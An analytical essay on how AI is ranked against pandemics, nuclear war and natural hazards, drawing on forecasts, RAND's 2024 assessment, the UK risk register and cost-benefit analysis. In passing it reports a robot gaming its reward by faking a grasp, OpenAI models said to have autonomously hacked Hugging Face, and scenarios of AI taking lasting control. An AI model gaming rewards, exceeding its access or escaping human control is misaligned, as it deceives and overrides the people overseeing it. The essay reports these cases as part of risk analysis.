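AI can cause a catastrophe through another hazard. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes to catastrophe. Loss of control is the most discussed, but AI could also speed up dangerous biology or make wars more destructive and harder to keep from escalating. If someone uses AI to design a pathogen that kills a billion people, an analyst could attribute the deaths to AI, pathogens, or both. The analyst would face the same choice with a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning system.

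Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe this century is 3 percent from loss of control over AI, 1 percent from an AI-designed pathogen, 1 percent from an AI-triggered nuclear war, 1 percent from other pathogens and 3 percent from other nuclear wars. If at most one of these happens, the total is 9 percent. The ranking depends on whether the AI-designed pathogen and the AI-triggered war are counted under AI, which puts AI first at 5 percent, or under pathogens and nuclear war, which puts nuclear war first at 4 percent.

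| Filing rule | AI | Nuclear war | Pathogens | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By what kills people | 3% | 4% | 2% | 9% |
| Under AI whenever AI is involved | 5% | 3% | 1% | 9% |
| Under both | 5% | 4% | 2% | 11% |

Nuclear war ranks first under one rule for classifying an AI-triggered nuclear war, and AI ranks first under the others. The EPA had the same trouble classifying polluted groundwater in 1987. Counting such a war under both hazards is reasonable when estimating how much risk each field could remove, because better control of either AI or nuclear weapons might prevent it. But adding the results together would wrongly count the same war twice, as would crediting two programs with preventing it.

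### Hazards with a record and hazards without one

The estimates in these rankings rest on very different evidence. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a calculation that puts the chance of human extinction from natural hazards below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century, based on how long humans and their ancestors have survived them. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95 percent of asteroids more than a kilometer wide. Even these estimates are uncertain, because a modern society that depends on long supply chains may be more fragile than the small groups that survived earlier disasters.

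Analysts have partial data on pandemics and nuclear war. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, and analysts can count nuclear warheads, of which there were about 12,500 in 2023. But nobody has deliberately caused a global pandemic with an engineered pathogen, and nobody has observed a nuclear winter.

AI has no record of catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal contrasts it with terrorism, where analysts can extrapolate from past deaths. AI has caused too few deaths to show a trend. Extrapolating from them would probably give a minute chance of extinction, and the estimate would be based on present systems, while the worry is about future ones.

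*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on such forecasts. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 3 percent as a measurement. But a hazard without a number tends to drop off a ranked list, much as pesticide residues dropped off the EPA advisers' health list in 1990. Leaving AI off would treat its risk as zero, and there is no better evidence for zero than for the forecasts.

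Uncertainty also distorts the top of a ranking. Suppose five hazards each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and an analyst's estimate for each is equally likely to be correct, ten times too high or ten times too low. There is an 87 percent chance that at least one estimate is ten times too high, so the hazard at the top would usually be there by mistake. Some real hazards are more uncertain than others, and the least understood one is the most likely to end up at the top, or far too low, through error alone.

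ÓhÉigeartaigh finds the risk of extinction from natural hazards extremely low and doubts that nuclear war or a natural pandemic could kill everyone directly. Of the AI scenarios, he links loss of control most directly to extinction, but notes that many leading researchers consider this highly unlikely. His review has no new table of probabilities, but it cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equally bad.

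### Whose assumptions

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small group's moral and empirical assumptions shape estimates like Ord's. They call the group's outlook techno-utopian. It combines the hope that people will move beyond human biology, the aim of maximizing total well-being, and the belief that effects on the far future usually matter most.

The moral assumptions are in the definition of the outcome being estimated. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Ord avoids this by referring only to humanity's potential, and would leave later generations to work out what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to a potential without first deciding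 which futures are good.

They object on empirical grounds to asking whether each hazard could kill everyone by itself. They think this question pushes AI up the ranking, because few facts limit the scenarios people can imagine for it. Climate change ranks lower because it does much of its damage indirectly, by weakening societies and adding to other shocks. They also criticize Ord for basing his AI estimate on a survey of machine-learning researchers, and warn that putting a number on what may be a personal hunch gives it scientific credibility.

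The tournament results are the best reply to Cremer and Kemp. The superforecasters ranked AI first for extinction, although only 9 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 42 percent of the specialists. Many of the ideas Cremer and Kemp criticize circulate in that movement. Counting deaths also requires no opinion about posthuman life, and Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction.

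This answers the moral objection better than the empirical one. The superforecasters' estimate for AI was about an eighth of the specialists', so the estimated risk still depended heavily on whom the organizers asked. The two groups also weren't wholly independent, since both had background material listing seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5 percent.

### From the size of a risk to a grant

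Some funders were already acting on such comparisons. By December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, according to Cremer and Kemp's 2021 version of *Democratising Risk*. Not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk.

Effective altruists usually move from the size of a problem to a priority by multiplying three factors:

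- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in spending
- neglectedness = percentage increase in spending ÷ extra dollars

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar, or marginal cost-effectiveness. People may find the separate factors easier to estimate. Ord's table is mainly about importance, as MichaelA noted. The invented example below shows how much the other factors can matter.

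| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 3% | 0.1% |
| Current spending | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Share of the risk removed by 1% more spending | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Increase in spending from an extra $10 million | 1% | 20% |
| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | 3 in a million | 20 in a million |

Hazard A is thirty times larger, yet the money does almost seven times as much good on B.

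The formula is true by definition, so its results are only as reliable as its inputs. Tractability is the hardest input to estimate, especially for a danger that does not yet exist. Multiplying the inputs also compounds their errors, so if each of the three factors could be ten times too high, the answer could be a thousand times too high. The calculation works only for small changes in spending, since returns usually diminish as spending grows.

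Funders often replace the ratios with rough scores, which reintroduces Morgenstern's assumption about neglected areas. Other people may have neglected a problem because they tried and failed to solve it. The formula fails for a field with no spending, since any grant is then an infinite percentage increase. Tractability can be negative, for instance if research meant to make AI safer also speeds up the development of dangerous systems. Cremer, in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), complained that the movement had adopted the framework with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it.

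The tournament's organizers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the hazards. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely to cause mass death. The organizers then asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these hazards. In the final survey, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war and put AI second. Their answers may differ because they thought AI risk was underfunded in 2022, which would favor it for extra money without making it the largest item in an entirely new budget.

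## AI in governments' assessments of catastrophic hazards

Governments compare AI with other hazards to decide who should prepare for what, mostly without using the forecasters' probabilities. In the United States, Congress ordered a comparison in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act, now part of the U.S. Code, required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment with officials from across the government. The first report to Congress was due by December 2023, with another due every ten years after that.

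The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which is narrower than Ord's definition. The risk of an AI taking lasting control but leaving people alive would therefore count as a global catastrophic risk under US law, but not as an existential risk.

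### RAND's six hazards

The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research center that the policy research organization RAND runs for it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024) reviewed the published research on six hazards. The researchers had to describe scenarios, estimate likelihood and consequences where that was feasible and credible, and judge whether each risk would grow over the next decade, but they did not have to rank the hazards.

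| Hazard | Likelihood | Most serious consequences | Quality of evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Worsens other catastrophes, destabilizes institutions, may disempower people | Little data and little rigorous modeling | Increasing |
| Asteroids and comets | 30 m wide: every 100 years; 300 m: every 100,000 years; 3 km: every 10 million years | From the loss of a city to possible extinction | Geological record and astronomical observations | Constant or decreasing |
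| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely; more than 4°C under 1% | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower economic growth | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Hundreds of millions killed directly, billions indirectly | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No figure | Mass death and illness, economic and social disruption | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones | Increasing |
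| Supervolcanoes | About every 15,000 years | Damaged ecosystems, then social instability and death | Clear that eruptions happen, weak on timing and global effects | Constant |

In one table, Willis and colleagues list the risk from AI as increasing over the next ten years, but they write elsewhere that the uncertainties are too large to determine the change with any confidence. They also mention human extinction as a possible result of nuclear war in their summary, but in their chapter on nuclear war they consider extinction unlikely with existing or foreseeable arsenals.

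The Act named "emerging technologies" as a threat but did not mention AI. The RAND team took the term to mean AI and synthetic biology, then moved synthetic biology into the chapter on pandemics. One entry therefore covers both natural and engineered pandemics, although Ord estimated that engineered pandemics were more than 300 times as likely as natural ones to cause an existential catastrophe.

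The six hazards cannot be ranked by likelihood from these figures. A supereruption has roughly a 1 in 150 chance per century and a three-kilometer asteroid strike about 1 in 100,000, but nuclear war could rank well above both or near the bottom. The figures also measure different outcomes. The volcanic figure is the probability of an eruption, whether or not it wrecks civilization, and the climate figure is the probability of reaching a given temperature.

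Willis and colleagues deliberately avoided a common probability scale because they expected expert elicitation to be inadequate for new or poorly understood risks. They said they would have low confidence in probabilities for such risks from any source for the foreseeable future. They also thought a single number would hide more information than it conveyed, because the hazards arise from different processes. They instead used four categories of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. Like the EPA staff in 1987, they never combined the four. The separate categories let them describe an AI catastrophe that kills few people, which a count of deaths would not capture.

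The closest the team comes to ranking the hazards is a chart that places them by the quality of the evidence and the geographic spread of the consequences. The chart is meant to match each hazard with a kind of response. Ordinary emergency planning suits small asteroids and stronger hurricanes, which are fairly well understood and do regional damage. For global, poorly understood hazards, the team recommends research and strategies that would work tolerably well across many scenarios.

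Willis and colleagues recommend developing plans when adequate evidence supports the assessment. This is sensible advice about methods, but it could distort priorities, because an official who followed it strictly would plan for hurricanes and commission studies on AI regardless of which was more dangerous. They also list ways to reduce each risk without estimating what these would cost or how much risk they would remove, so officials cannot use the assessment to decide where additional spending would do the most good.

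### AI as a multiplier of other risks

The AI chapter describes few catastrophes that AI would cause by itself. An asteroid or a warhead destroys things physically, whereas AI has to act through people or other systems, and Willis and colleagues compare it to gasoline poured on a fire. Someone might deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, or AI in an important system might pursue something other than what people wanted. In one experiment the chapter describes, a person rewarded a robot hand for appearing to grab a ball. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grab and earned the reward.

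The chapter then discusses how AI could affect the other hazards. It considers a machine launching nuclear missiles by itself much less likely than a faulty AI system convincing leaders that an attack has begun. A government might also start a war because it overestimated AI's ability to find and destroy all of an enemy's weapons before they could be used.

For pandemics, the main worry is that AI could help someone design a pathogen, but one of the chapter's main examples is about chemicals. Researchers took a drug-discovery model, rewarded it for toxicity, and generated new candidate chemical weapons. Someone would still have to make the molecules to use them, and the experiment is only indirect evidence about viruses.

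Willis and colleagues illustrate environmental damage with an imagined AI that clears forests to maximize harvests because nobody told it that forests were valuable. They judge AI about as likely to be the means of a global environmental catastrophe as people are to cause one anyway, a likelihood they consider already high. The comparison doesn't show how much risk AI adds, which someone budgeting for AI safety would need to know.

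Disruption of institutions has a small precedent in 2012, when a fault in new trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day. An AI failure could spread through markets or power grids in a similar way, but the authors expect that whether it became a catastrophe would depend more on the fragility of those systems than on any new power of AI.

They are most skeptical about human disempowerment, in which AI takes control and people cannot regain it. They call its likelihood over a century unknowable, find no compelling evidence that it could happen within 30 years, and describe the scenarios as thought exercises.

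This last judgment is weaker than it sounds, because a lack of evidence that something could happen doesn't show that it can't. Willis and colleagues warn in an earlier chapter that low confidence does not mean low probability. The AI chapter is also dated. Its example of an AI error that people failed to notice is a lawyer who submitted court cases invented by ChatGPT. Members of Congress have since been able to cite a more serious incident, though one far from a global catastrophe, in which OpenAI's models autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. Their bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

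The idea of AI as a multiplier has lasted better. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) also emphasized how AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks. Treating AI as a multiplier raises the problem of double counting, which the RAND team avoided by never adding the hazards together.

### After the assessment

The department published the assessment in late October 2024, ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) discussed it two weeks later. The Act also called for a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe and a national exercise to test it. Neither the department nor FEMA appears to have published a strategy based on the RAND findings, though work may have continued out of public view. In the first week of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump called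 for dissolving FEMA in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026).

The next report to Congress is not due until 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but too long for AI, since the RAND chapter on AI was partly out of date within two years.

### Britain's two lists

Britain scores its risks on a grid. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment, and covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials give each one a likelihood and an impact from 1 to 5. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out the likelihood bands:

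| Score | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. For each risk, officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible. They exclude highly unlikely extremes, which are the cases that interest researchers who study extinction.

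The likelihoods cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. The different horizons distort comparisons between the two groups, although the UK Government presents the scales as a consistent way to compare risks. If a flood and a cyberattack each had a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, the flood would have an almost 10 percent chance over five years and score 4, while the cyberattack would have about a 4 percent chance over two years and score 3. A reader would wrongly conclude that the flood was more likely.

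A pandemic from an unknown pathogen has the highest impact score, 5, and a likelihood score of 4, which means a probability of at least 5 percent over five years. If that probability stayed at 5 percent, such a pandemic would be more likely than not within a century. The officials clearly have a much less deadly outcome in mind than the forecasting tournament did.

AI has no separate entry on this grid because the government classes it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes security, the economy or the way of life. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks, including climate change, using a separate method, and lists AI under technology and cyber security. Officials who update the main register must also show how chronic risks make sudden emergencies worse. They note, for example, that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to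 launch.

In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios of people losing control of AI. The minister, Jarvis (2026), answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government kept all risks under review and that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. Defence Online (2026) reported that the government added seven risks in July. They include interference in democracy, failures of digital systems and a cyberattack on the water supply, but not loss of control over AI.

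Forecasts of an AI catastrophe would fit on the register's likelihood scale. The tournament specialists' estimate of a 12 percent chance by 2100, spread evenly over the years, comes to about 0.8 percent every five years, which would score 2. The superforecasters' 2.13 percent would score 1. The register already includes risks with both scores. AI is missing from the grid because officials regard it as a gradual pressure. That description fits a slow loss of human control over institutions but not a sudden accident.

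The classification matters less for emergency response than for prevention. British planners prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. Hospitals would need much the same beds and protective equipment whether or not someone had used AI to design the pathogen, but an official trying to prevent the outbreak would need to know whether AI was involved.

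### What "alongside" means

The best-known comparison of AI with other catastrophes is a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed in May 2023. It called on the world to make preventing human extinction from AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks". It gave nuclear war and pandemics as examples, but did not score any of these risks.

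The statement places AI among the problems that deserve the world's attention, without ranking them or assigning any of them a share of a budget. Ord, who ranked AI far above nuclear war, could accept it, and so could a superforecaster who thought nuclear war the more likely cause of mass death. The statement also compares different endpoints, since it specifies extinction for AI but not for the other two hazards.

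In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist objected that pandemics and nuclear war were more tangible concerns. The evidence for those two is more tangible, because both have happened in some form. But a less tangible danger is not necessarily smaller, and governments might reasonably prioritize one they understand poorly.

Public agreement with the statement would not be a ranking either, because a person can agree without giving up anything else. Pollsters in the 1980s had the same difficulty, since respondents could call any number of environmental problems very serious. To get a ranking, a pollster has to make people choose between threats or divide a fixed budget among them. Even then, the answers may not match the size of the harm. Willis and colleagues cite psychological research in which people react less to each additional death as the number of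 deaths rises.

### How much to spend

A government can decide whether a program is worth its cost without ranking the hazards. Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They want this analysis to replace a common argument from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously. They think democratic governments cannot use the longtermist argument because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in existential risk.

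Cost-benefit analysis starts from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If each of a million people would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of about that size. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone in a country, a program breaks even when it reduces the probability by:

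cost ÷ (population × value of a statistical life)

For a population of 330 million, with each life valued at $10 million, a $1 billion program justifies its cost if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 1 in 3.3 million. That reduction is worth roughly $3 to each person. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of the population, the reduction has to be ten times as large, or about 1 in 330,000. The formula sets an upper limit on the insurance premium, whose size the 1990 EPA committee had left open.

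The calculation counts only the deaths of the country's present population. Shulman and Thornley would let governments add whatever citizens are willing to pay, for altruistic reasons, to protect future generations. Their case depends on the empirical assumptions that the catastrophes are likely enough to matter and that affordable programs would make them less likely. It also assumes that the value people put on avoiding small personal risks still applies when everyone would die together. Many people consider the end of humanity worse than the same number of separate deaths, and for them the calculation sets the limit too low.

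The reduction in probability is the hardest part to defend, because nobody could check whether a billion-dollar AI safety program had lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 3 million, by far more, or not at all. Supporters can reply that the threshold is so low that even a pessimist should expect a competent program to meet it. But this also makes the test easy to abuse, since almost any proposal passes if its backers can claim a tiny effect on the chance of extinction. An agency would need independent evidence that the program works, such as tests of whether a safeguard prevents the failures it was designed for.

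Cost-benefit arguments also face a political objection. They influence civil servants making routine decisions, but they bore many voters and repel others. This is a reason to campaign with different arguments, but it does not affect whether a program passes the cost-benefit test.
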